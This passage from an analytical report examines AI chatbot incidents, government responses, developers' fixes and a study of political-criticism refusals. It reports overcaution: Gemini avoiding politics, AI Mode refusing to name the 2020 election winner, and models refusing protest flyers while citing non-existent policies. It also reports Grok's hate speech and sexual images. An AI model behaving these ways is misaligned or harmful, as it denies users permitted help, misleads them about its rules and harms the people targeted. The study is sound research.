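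By then officials had a year of embarrassments to cite, and xAI could no longer plausibly present each as an isolated accident. But the images of January 2026 also did far more direct harm than a strange answer about a baseball player, and that alone could explain the stronger reaction.

### Nine possible causes

Journalists and officials have suggested many reasons why some incidents escalate. The table compares nine incidents that led to formal action with three that apparently did not. An output counts as public if the system itself published it. An election counts as near if a national vote was due within three months. "Partly" under "Earlier quarrel" means that authorities had previously dealt with the company over a complaint or a case, but there had been no open dispute. Several of these classifications are debatable.

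| Incident | Public? | Clear from a screenshot? | Local language? | Usable law? | Named or child victim? | Election near? | Earlier quarrel? | Slow or mocking reply? | Formal action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: ChatGPT leak, 2023 | No | Partly | – | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| India: Gemini on Modi, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
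| South Korea: DeepSeek, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not known | Yes |
| Turkey: Grok on Erdogan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Poland: Grok on Tusk, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| United States: Adam Raine's death, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| France: Grok on Auschwitz, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
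| Indonesia and Malaysia: Grok's images, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| California: Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No | No | – | Partly | A company | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abroad only | Partly | No | No | No | None known |
| South Africa: Grok on "white genocide", 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None cited | No | No | Yes | Yes | None known |
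| Norway: ChatGPT's false murder story | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not known | None known |

**Public posts and plain screenshots.** Five of the nine escalated incidents began in private chats or inside a company's systems, so an incident can escalate even if the chatbot didn't post publicly. Tay and the South African episode show that public posts don't always lead to escalation. It matters more whether an output eventually reaches the public in a form people understand at once. Gemini's answer about Modi was private until a journalist posted it beside the answers about Trump and Zelensky. Grok often replies in public posts of under 450 characters, which don't need a journalist to publish them or make them clear. By contrast, a stranger reading ChatGPT's story about the Norwegian couldn't have known that it was false.

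A clear screenshot probably affects how quickly an incident escalates more than how it ends. The Turkish court and the French prosecutors acted within days, but DeepSeek's answers about kimchi became a story only after someone compared them.

**The local language** may matter because officials and voters can read an answer written in it, and a prosecutor can quote it in court without arguing over a translation. This explanation fits the cases in Turkey, Poland and France, and it may be why no French prosecutor pursued Tay's English posts. But English is an official language in South Africa, where Grok's replies led to no formal action, and Grok's images needed no translation in any country.

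**A law that fits.** All nine escalated incidents have some entry for this factor, but that is nearly true by definition, because escalation means formal action and officials normally have to cite a law when they take it. This largely explains why the factor looks like the best predictor in the table. The Norwegian case suggests that a fitting law is not enough. European data protection law requires accurate data, and the digital rights group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on the man's behalf. Popchanovska and colleagues found no decision or fine in the articles they used, although those articles may be too early to include one.

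The law seems to influence the kind of action that follows. In Turkey, a court soon issued an order under the country's insult law, while in India, where it was doubtful that the rule applied, the ministry issued only a non-binding advisory.

**Five of the nine incidents involved a named victim or a child.** In three of those, the victim was a serving president or prime minister, with ministers and prosecutors ready to respond on his behalf. The Norwegian was also named, and ChatGPT's claim about him was far worse than anything Gemini wrote about Modi, but he had to find a campaign group to take up his case. Being named mainly helps people who are already powerful. Children are the exception, because hardly any politician will defend a company's right to sexualise them or give them advice on suicide.

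Only the Indian incident came shortly before a national election, and chance could easily explain that. A country that votes every four or five years spends about 5% or 6% of its time in the three months before an election. If nine incidents happened at random dates, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one fell in such a period. The election may still have mattered in India, where Chandrasekhar stood for parliament that spring, but the table doesn't provide enough evidence for a general rule.

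The table has no column for whether an official stood to gain by acting, because nobody can code this fairly after the fact. A critic can always find a benefit, such as publicity or a larger mandate, when a minister acts, and can say that a minister who stayed silent had nothing to gain. A fair test would have to define the benefit beforehand, for instance by counting only officials who are seeking office or whose agency's powers are under review at the time.

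An existing quarrel with a developer or its owner may make action easier for one government and more dangerous for another, depending on what else the government wants from the owner's home country. French prosecutors already had an open file on X, which made it easy to act. South Africa's quarrel had the opposite effect, because a protest risked making a much larger dispute worse. Indonesia and Malaysia had no comparable quarrel and blocked Grok anyway.

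**A slow or mocking reply.** Malaysia's regulator said it blocked Grok because it found the replies to its notices inadequate. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini probably made matters worse. But a quick response doesn't always prevent government action. Google said it had worked quickly to fix Gemini's answer, and India's ministry still issued an advisory a week later. Some slow replies also go unpunished. In May 2025, xAI left reporters waiting for more than a day, with no known consequence in South Africa.

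### What comparison would settle it?

None of these factors clearly separates the nine incidents that escalated from the three that didn't, and it wouldn't prove much if one did. Studying mainly escalated incidents can show what they have in common, but not whether those features contributed to the escalation, because incidents that nobody acted on may share them.

Escalated incidents alone can't show whether public posts are riskier for a developer, because the escalation rate also depends on how many public posts were involved in incidents that didn't escalate. Suppose that 10 incidents out of 1,000 escalated, and that 8 of the 10 involved public posts. If 800 of the 1,000 incidents involved public posts, the rate is 1% for both public outputs (8 in 800) and private ones (2 in 200). If only 80 involved public posts, the rates are 10% for public outputs and about 0.2% for private ones, and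 publicity matters a great deal.

Grok accounts for four of the nine, which adds another complication. It posts in public, it has produced cruder material than its rivals, and its owner has quarrelled with several governments. Almost every Grok case has all three features, so the table can't separate their effects. The three small incidents are also a poor sample, because Tay is famous and hardly anybody remembers a typical incident that didn't escalate.

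In a better study, researchers would draw incidents at random from the databases and code each factor without knowing what happened next. They would then search all the coverage, instead of one article, for any state action over the following year in every country concerned. They would need a large sample. If 1% of incidents escalated, a sample of 480, the number that Mumtaz and colleagues coded, would contain about five that did.

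It would take less work to start with the escalated incidents and match each with several that did not escalate but were of the same kind and happened in the same country within the same few months. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way. The method can't give the overall rate of escalation, but it can show whether, say, child victims are more common among the incidents that escalated.

Grok's images of January 2026 also allow a comparison between countries. People almost everywhere could use the same tool in the same weeks, so differences in the system, its owner or the company's behaviour can explain little of the variation in how governments responded. Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, while Britain, India and California opened cases and many others did nothing that made the news. A researcher could compare how easily each government can block a service, how often it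 had done so before, how many local victims came forward and how much the country depends on American trade. If governments that habitually block pornography or gambling sites were more likely to block Grok, the way a state already treats the internet would explain much of the escalation, and what the chatbot did would explain less.

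## How do developers respond, and what do their fixes change?

After an incident, a developer has to fix its system and explain the failure, often before its engineers know the cause. The fastest fixes change only what people can see, while slower ones change the model or the software around it and sometimes cause another incident.

### Six repairs, roughly from fastest to slowest

Deleting a post takes seconds once someone has found it, but finding it can take much longer. X, for example, was slow to remove Grok's images of children in January 2026. Deleting posts doesn't affect private chats or change the model, so the next user can get the same answer. It also removes evidence that a researcher or a court might need.

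Switching off the whole feature is the most reliable quick repair, because the feature can't produce anything while it is off. Engineers often build a new feature with a switch that does this. But everyone loses the harmless uses too, and the fault is still there when the feature comes back. The switch may also cover less than people assume. When xAI froze Grok's account on X in July 2025, users could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

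Editing the system prompt takes minutes or hours and affects every new conversation. Because the edit is quick and easy to reverse, developers are tempted to make it without much testing. It doesn't change the tendencies the model learned in training, and a line written for one problem can change answers on unrelated subjects.

An output filter usually takes longer because engineers have to build it and choose a threshold. The filter, often a smaller AI model, scores each answer or image and blocks those above the threshold. Suppose users request a million images in a day and 1,000 of the results are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest lets 50 abusive images through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. A stricter threshold lets fewer abusive images through but blocks more harmless ones. The main model still generates the abusive images, so anyone who can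 run it without the filter can get them.

A company can also restrict a feature to certain countries or to paying users. It can estimate a user's country from their internet address, and it already knows who subscribes. If the billing system exists, these restrictions can be even quicker to set up than a filter. A country restriction may satisfy the government that complained, but it leaves the tool unchanged elsewhere, and users can bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. A paywall reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but the company then earns money from any abuse that continues.

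Retraining takes weeks or months and is the only one of the six that changes what the model itself tends to produce. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Popchanovska and colleagues cite critics who think this may hide bad behaviour without removing it. Retraining can also overcorrect. Gemini's images of Black Vikings came from an attempt to correct an earlier failing of image generators.

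### xAI and the 16 hours in July 2025

xAI gave an unusually detailed account of why Grok had abused politicians and praised Hitler. It published the account on Grok's own X account late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of it.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the text before it reaches the model. The update accidentally restored old instructions that xAI had retired. They were active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when it was around midnight in Warsaw and 1 a.m. on 9 July in Ankara. If xAI's times are right, it had already disabled the instructions when the Turkish court and the Polish minister acted on 9 July.

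To find the harmful lines, engineers used ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad answers stop. They identified three:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

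None of these instructions looks dangerous alone, but their effect depends on the thread, which the model receives along with them. Matching the tone produces a chatty answer in a thread about baseball but makes a slur more likely in a thread full of slurs. xAI said the lines led Grok to reinforce a thread's leanings, including hate speech, and to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of refusing. The ban on repetition probably made this worse, because a reply that has to match an extremist post without repeating it has to add something new. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread and can influence the next reply.

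This explanation fits the Polish posts well, since some users there had set the tone themselves. It fits other replies less well because, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting.

xAI deleted the offensive replies, removed the old code and, in its words, "refactored the entire system". It also promised to publish the new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Publication has real value, since users found the February 2025 instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump in prompts that xAI had left open. But the July fault lay in code that added instructions on their way to the model. Someone reading a published prompt could miss lines added that way. To rule it out, an outsider would need the complete text that the model receives for a given post.

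#### Was the model not at fault?

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that Wccftech quotes. It also called the episode isolated, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*.

The ablation supports part of this. If the abuse stopped when engineers removed the three lines, Grok needed those lines to behave that way. That doesn't show that every model would have praised Hitler under the same instructions. To test that, someone would have to give other developers' models the same lines and the same threads. If the others mostly refused, Grok's training would also be part of the cause.

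Musk's own remarks don't fully match the official account. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe a badly instructed model or a badly trained one. Four days later, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he complained that the internet contains a mountain of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and little in between. That complaint is about training data, and therefore about the model. According to Website Planet, the technology news site TechCrunch found that Grok's newest model seemed to consult Musk's posts when users asked about controversial subjects. This evidence doesn't disprove xAI's explanation for those 16 hours, but it suggests that the old instructions were not the only cause of Grok's odd answers.

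The word "isolated" is the weakest part of the statement. In February, xAI blamed an employee for the line about Musk and Trump. In May, after the "white genocide" replies, it blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised a team to monitor Grok's behaviour. Less than two months later, another faulty change ran for 16 hours. xAI says staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so Grok must have kept posting for at least three hours while they investigated. It would have been better to freeze the account before investigating.

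Nobody outside xAI knows whether the same mechanism caused Grok's posts about Auschwitz in November. But Grok was answering a leading question in a Holocaust denier's thread, and the July repair should have made it safer in exactly that situation.

### Google on Modi and elections

Google replied to the Indian minister within a day, saying that Gemini, "a creativity and productivity tool", may not always be reliable on current events and politics, according to Business Today's *Google admits to Gemini AI's inaccuracies on political topics* (2024). Google had used nearly the same wording a day earlier in its apology for Gemini's historical images, so it was probably a stock sentence. In the part of the reply that the Indian press quoted, Google didn't explain why Gemini had answered about Modi but not about Trump or Zelensky, or say what it had changed.

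In March 2024, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering many questions about elections, in India and elsewhere. The row over Gemini's answer about Modi may have hurried the Indian launch, but it didn't cause the policy. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) notes that Google had announced the plan in December 2023, two months before that answer. Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* reports that the limits were already active in the United States and India, and quotes a spokesperson who called them part of the planned approach.

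Google later extended the limits to other products, including the AI summaries in its search results and Gemini's image generator. In March 2025, a year after the Indian announcement, Gemini still wouldn't discuss politics, among other subjects, in tests for Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025). A topic limit like this blocks useful answers as well as embarrassing ones, and it doesn't make the model more accurate.

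Google had loosened its limits on election answers by June 2026. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search page, now answered questions about elections, although ordinary search results still left out AI content on the subject. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to these products. Accuracy was still a problem across the industry. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

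#### A check that failed

Refusals returned a week before the midterms, and Google says this was accidental. Late on 27 October, a user posted a screenshot in which Google's AI Mode declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that the next day AI Mode responded with a referral to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app named Biden and gave the vote totals.

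Molloy (2026) collected other tests in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* AI Mode confirmed that Trump won in 2016 but wouldn't say whether he or Biden won in 2020. Reporters who used a VPN to appear to be in Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan got a direct answer. A journalist in Britain also got one, until she switched her VPN to the United States.

A Google spokesperson blamed a "technical gap". AI Mode checks its answers about recent elections against news coverage or Associated Press results, and its answers about older ones against historical records. Apparently neither check covered 2020. Google said the 2022 Senate races had the same problem. Molloy guesses that when the check found nothing to compare an answer with, the software sent the user elsewhere. By 6:35 that evening, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

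The explanation is plausible, and it would account for the refusals about 2020 and 2022 but not 2016. Google did not explain the difference between countries, though perhaps it runs the check only for American users. As Molloy says, nobody outside the company can confirm any of this. The case shows that every filter's designer has to decide what the system should do when the check itself fails. Refusing is a sensible default when someone asks how to build a weapon, but refusing to say who won a past election itself causes a scandal.

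### Google's images of people

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) is the clearest published diagnosis in any of these cases. In it, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, apologised and named two causes.

Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to have the same ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those about a specific historical setting, so users saw invented diversity. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, including requests to draw particular groups.

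Raghavan's account is unclear because "tuning" could mean further training or hidden words that the software adds to a user's request, and those need different repairs. But people can still test it. If Raghavan is right, a repaired tool should still show a variety of football players and should depict popes accurately.

Google switched off Gemini's images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In August 2024 it announced their return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying users, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Six months is a long time to withdraw a prominent feature, which suggests that the repair involved more than changing a line in a prompt. An outsider could test the repair by giving the new model the February requests a few hundred times each.

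### The withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is a family of small Google models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had generated false criminal allegations against her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, with links to news articles that didn't exist.

On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that AI Studio was for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use Google had never intended. Other companies' software could still call the model through Google's servers. Google didn't tell VentureBeat whether it had saved developers' existing Gemma projects.

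Senator Marsha Blackburn objects in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so removing one website did nothing to contain them. She is right, and the point applies to every model with downloadable weights, because the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one.

Google had told her that such inventions are unavoidable in language models. She also argued that Google's choices caused the harm, because Gemini didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question. One good answer proves little when answers vary, but she was partly right. No developer can eliminate inventions, but its choices affect how often they occur, and Google had chosen to let the public question a small model with fewer safeguards.

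The withdrawal lasted five months. Google released a new generation on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and its announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists the two larger versions as available in AI Studio. The new generation may make things up less often, but the announcement highlights better reasoning and coding and does not offer a solution to Blackburn's complaint.

### X's image limits and OpenAI's parental controls

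On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account, @grok. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

AI Forensics measured a sharp drop in revealing images on X on 13 and 14 January, too early for the second announcement to explain it. X had probably tightened a filter before announcing it, because a paywall alone should reduce the number of images more than the share that are sexual. But explicit images were still available through Grok's own app and website, so the model could evidently still make them, and the safeguards there were weaker than on X.

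The harm that Adam Raine's parents alleged came from long private conversations with ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no post to delete. In September 2025, a month after they sued, it introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI also applies stricter content limits to the teenager's account and may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but the parent cannot read the conversations.

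These controls help families that already know about the problem. The teenager has to agree to the link and can open another account. No setting helps an adult who, like Sewell Setzer's therapist, doesn't know that the child uses a chatbot. The controls also don't address how the model behaves with a distressed adult.

OpenAI did announce some changes closer to the cause. Popchanovska and colleagues report that the company admitted its model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. It said ChatGPT would help people think through personal problems instead of answering directly, and would remind them to take breaks. After Raine's death it promised easier access to emergency services and trusted contacts. Character.AI announced that it had recruited new leaders for safety and for content policy, along with more safety engineers, but the effect of such hiring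 is hard for outsiders to evaluate. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so a useful test would simulate long conversations with a user in growing distress and measure how the replies change after the first hundred messages.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Popchanovska and colleagues apply W. Timothy Coombs's theory of crisis communication to AI. Coombs sorts organisations' responses into three groups. A company can deny, by rejecting the accusation, attacking the accuser or finding a scapegoat. It can diminish, by offering an excuse or arguing that the harm was slight. Or it can rebuild, by apologising or paying compensation. The right choice depends on how much responsibility the public assigns to the company. People blame a company less for a technical error than for a human error or deliberate misconduct, and more if it has had similar crises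 before.

This gives developers a strong reason to describe decisions as glitches. Terms like "deprecated code", "hallucination" and "technical gap" all suggest an accident. The descriptions may be accurate, but someone also decided to leave old instructions in the code or to let the public question a model built for developers.

Some companies respond to an AI incident by finding a scapegoat, sometimes the AI itself. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who he said hadn't yet absorbed "xAI's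 culture". But letting one employee change the instructions for millions of conversations without approval is a management problem, wherever that employee used to work.

| Response | Coombs's group | What the repair changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Modi, February 2024 | Diminish | Not stated | Gemini still avoided politics in March 2025 |
| Google on images of people, February 2024 | Rebuild | Feature off, then a new image model | Images of people returned after six months |
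| xAI on the Musk and Trump instruction, February 2025 | Deny (scapegoat) | One line of the prompt | Another prompt fault in May |
| xAI on Grok's abuse, July 2025 | Rebuild, with a technical excuse | Old instructions and the code that restored them | Holocaust denial in November |
| OpenAI after Adam Raine's death, 2025 | Closest to rebuild | Account settings, some model behaviour | No clear public test |
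| Google on Gemma, October 2025 | Diminish | Access through one website | Gemma 4 on the same website in April 2026 |
| X on Grok's images, January 2026 | Deny (blaming users) | Access and output on X | Sexual deepfakes on Grok.com in June |
| Google on AI Mode, October 2026 | Diminish | Apparently the check on answers | Correct answers the same evening |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, X's threat to punish users who prompted illegal images could count as enforcing its rules, but it also shifted blame away from the company that had built the tool.

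A company's public statement doesn't reliably show how well it fixed the problem. xAI's July apology was the fullest of the eight responses and named a specific cause, yet French prosecutors were looking at Grok four months later. Google's explanation, a "technical gap", was thin, but AI Mode worked again within hours. It is more useful to compare how far back each company traced the cause. Google traced the images to its tuning and then replaced the image model. xAI traced the abuse to three lines in the prompt and the code that restored them, but did not address the harder question of why prompt changes kept reaching the public untested. With Gemma and Grok's images, the companies mostly changed who could use the model and what it could output.

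Popchanovska and colleagues found denial or avoidance in only 3.3% to 4.4% of their classified entries, depending on the database. They think the true share is higher because the press rarely covers a company's silence. They also warn that a reported repair may never have happened, or may not have lasted. The technology site CNET told its staff it would stop using AI to write articles after readers found errors, but by the following month it was reportedly preparing to start again.

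A regulator or research group could gather better evidence inexpensively by keeping a fixed list of requests and sending each one a hundred times before and after a repair. It could repeat the test three months later on every website and app, and in every country, where the model is available. AI Forensics came closest to this with its tests of Grok's images. The EU's nudification ban may now give companies a reason to run such tests, since a company without a count from before the repair will find it hard to show that its safeguards work.

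## Do chatbots now avoid criticising governments that punish criticism?

A developer can also avoid trouble with a government by releasing a model that won't criticise it. Few people would notice, because a refusal gives them little worth sharing. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to rule on disputed posts on its platforms, tested ten models for such refusals. The Board reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the models refused to write political criticism more than twice as often when the target was a government that punishes its critics. But two of the ten never refused, and the Board could not tell why the others did.

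### How the test worked

The ten models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board asked the models about five "restrictive" jurisdictions, which have and actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared these with five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

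Each jurisdiction had four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. The researchers made seven requests about each target:

- **Criticism.** Two requests asked for a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick.
- **Opinion.** Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it.
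- **Violence.** Two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

They sent each request to each model five times, because answers vary. That makes 14,000 requests, of which technical faults spoiled 476.

The researchers sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of the ten jurisdictions' laws apply. They reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional safety filters there. They also used the same short system prompt to tell every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. They therefore tested the models without the system prompts and output filters that companies add to their public chatbots.

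The researchers counted evasions as refusals, including limericks that said nothing negative about their target and opinions that gave both sides equal weight without reaching a yes or no. People labelled 1,090 answers, which the researchers used to build an automatic classifier for each of the seven requests. They then tested the classifiers on 390 other answers that people had labelled independently. The classifiers were right 97% of the time, with five missed refusals and five false alarms, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the main result.

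### What happened to 100 requests

On average, the ten models in the study refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks criticising the permissive governments, such as Britain's, and 34% of requests for those criticising the restrictive ones, such as Saudi Arabia's.

The Oversight Board also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. The estimated odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 27. The simple averages give odds only about three times as high (34 to 66, against 14 to 86). The adjusted figure is higher partly because it compares each AI model with itself, while the averages include some models that never refuse. Because the data cover only ten jurisdictions, it is safer to say that chatbots refused more than twice as often for restrictive jurisdictions.

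The averages hide very large differences between the models. The text of the study gives both rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

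GPT-5.2 refused often, but about equally for both groups. Google's two models behaved completely differently from each other, so a single company-wide rule can't explain both. Claude Opus 4, which is not in the table, refused requests about permissive jurisdictions most often. It refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four, and accounted for roughly four in ten of all refusals about permissive jurisdictions.

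The pattern is clearest in the flyers about named leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests about each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and Thailand's King Vajiralongkorn, but wrote all five about each of Donald Trump and King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer about Trump, Charles and Turkey's President Erdogan but none about Cambodia's king. With only five attempts per leader, a difference between three refusals and four means little, but repeated splits of five against none are hard to attribute to chance.

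#### China, Taiwan and Turkey

Calvert singles out China's refusal rate of 45%. The site CounterVortex lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the four jurisdictions with the highest rates. Taiwan, a democracy with strong protection for free speech, was fifth, ahead of Turkey in sixth.

The Claude models account for much of Taiwan's refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. (The study's Taiwan table seems to mix up some of the other models' rows, because it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing a quarter of these requests, while the figure in the text is zero.) No Taiwanese law can explain these refusals. The model may have learned to treat anything related to the Taiwan-China dispute as sensitive, which is a different fault from deferring to censorship laws.

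#### The reasons the models gave

Some refusals cited a country's law. When asked for a flyer about the Thai king, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not generate content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". Lèse-majesté is the crime of insulting a monarch, and Thai law does not apply to most people writing flyers in Australia.

Chatbots justified other refusals with rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdogan on the grounds that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five about Trump. Such an explanation, like Grok's false claim that it had deleted its Auschwitz post, can mislead users, who may believe that the company has an even-handed policy.

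### Opinions followed a different pattern

The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for permissive and restrictive jurisdictions alike. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were especially reluctant, while Grok, Llama and both DeepSeek models almost always answered. The Board thinks this mostly reflects the developers' choices. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

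Refusal rates for requests involving violence also differed little overall, at 94% and 92%. The exception was Grok 4 Fast, which refused 61% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 89% for restrictive ones, so its clean record on flyers and limericks doesn't mean that it treats all governments alike.

The differences reappeared in the opinions the models did give. They were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, often on democratic grounds, and more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive. The reasoning behind that advice often suggests concern for the protester rather than deference to dictators. Of 232 answers advising against protests in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 (57%) mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government,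 and nearly always cited human rights.

The answers from DeepSeek's two models are harder to excuse. Whenever they answered that question about a Chinese target, both advised against protesting, and all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China's authorities were favourable.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

The Oversight Board used only English, but a study published in the journal *Nature* in May 2026 shows that the language of a question also affects chatbots' answers. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when the study's researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how you define democracy.

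In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such differences to the training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included similar text.

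An experiment then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Researchers took Llama 2, an older Meta model whose training data included little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state media documents. When they asked the original and retrained models the same questions in Chinese, the retrained one gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that after training on 64,000 documents, the model no longer called China an autocracy and described it as democratic.

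The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. But its tests of commercial models found an effect in the same direction. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

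The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each with its own dominant language, and found that answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, the local-language and English answers differed little. The comparison shows only a correlation, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The researchers later repeated it on GPT-5.5, a newer model, and got the same result.

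The researchers found no evidence that governments had meant to influence chatbots. Governments controlled newspapers long before chatbots existed, and models seem to absorb the resulting coverage as a side effect. But the researchers expect governments to try to influence chatbots deliberately, if they aren't already, because a chatbot can repeat an official line without revealing where it came from.

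### What could cause the refusals?

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a refusal that suppresses politically sensitive content, and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish from other refusals. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only "I can't help with that", which would be consistent with protecting either the user or the king.

Training data explains the slant in Chinese answers well, but it less obviously explains the refusals in English. English writing about Xi or Mohammed bin Salman contains plenty of criticism. But English writing also includes many reports of people jailed for insulting the Thai king, and a model could learn from those that such criticism is dangerous.

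**Caution about the user's safety** fits several of the results. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a person is more likely to be arrested over a flyer. The test's wording probably encouraged this caution, because each flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model reached through a cloud service normally receives only the text, not the user's internet address, so nothing indicated that the user was in Australia. A request about Thailand would naturally suggest that somebody was about to hand out the flyer in Bangkok.

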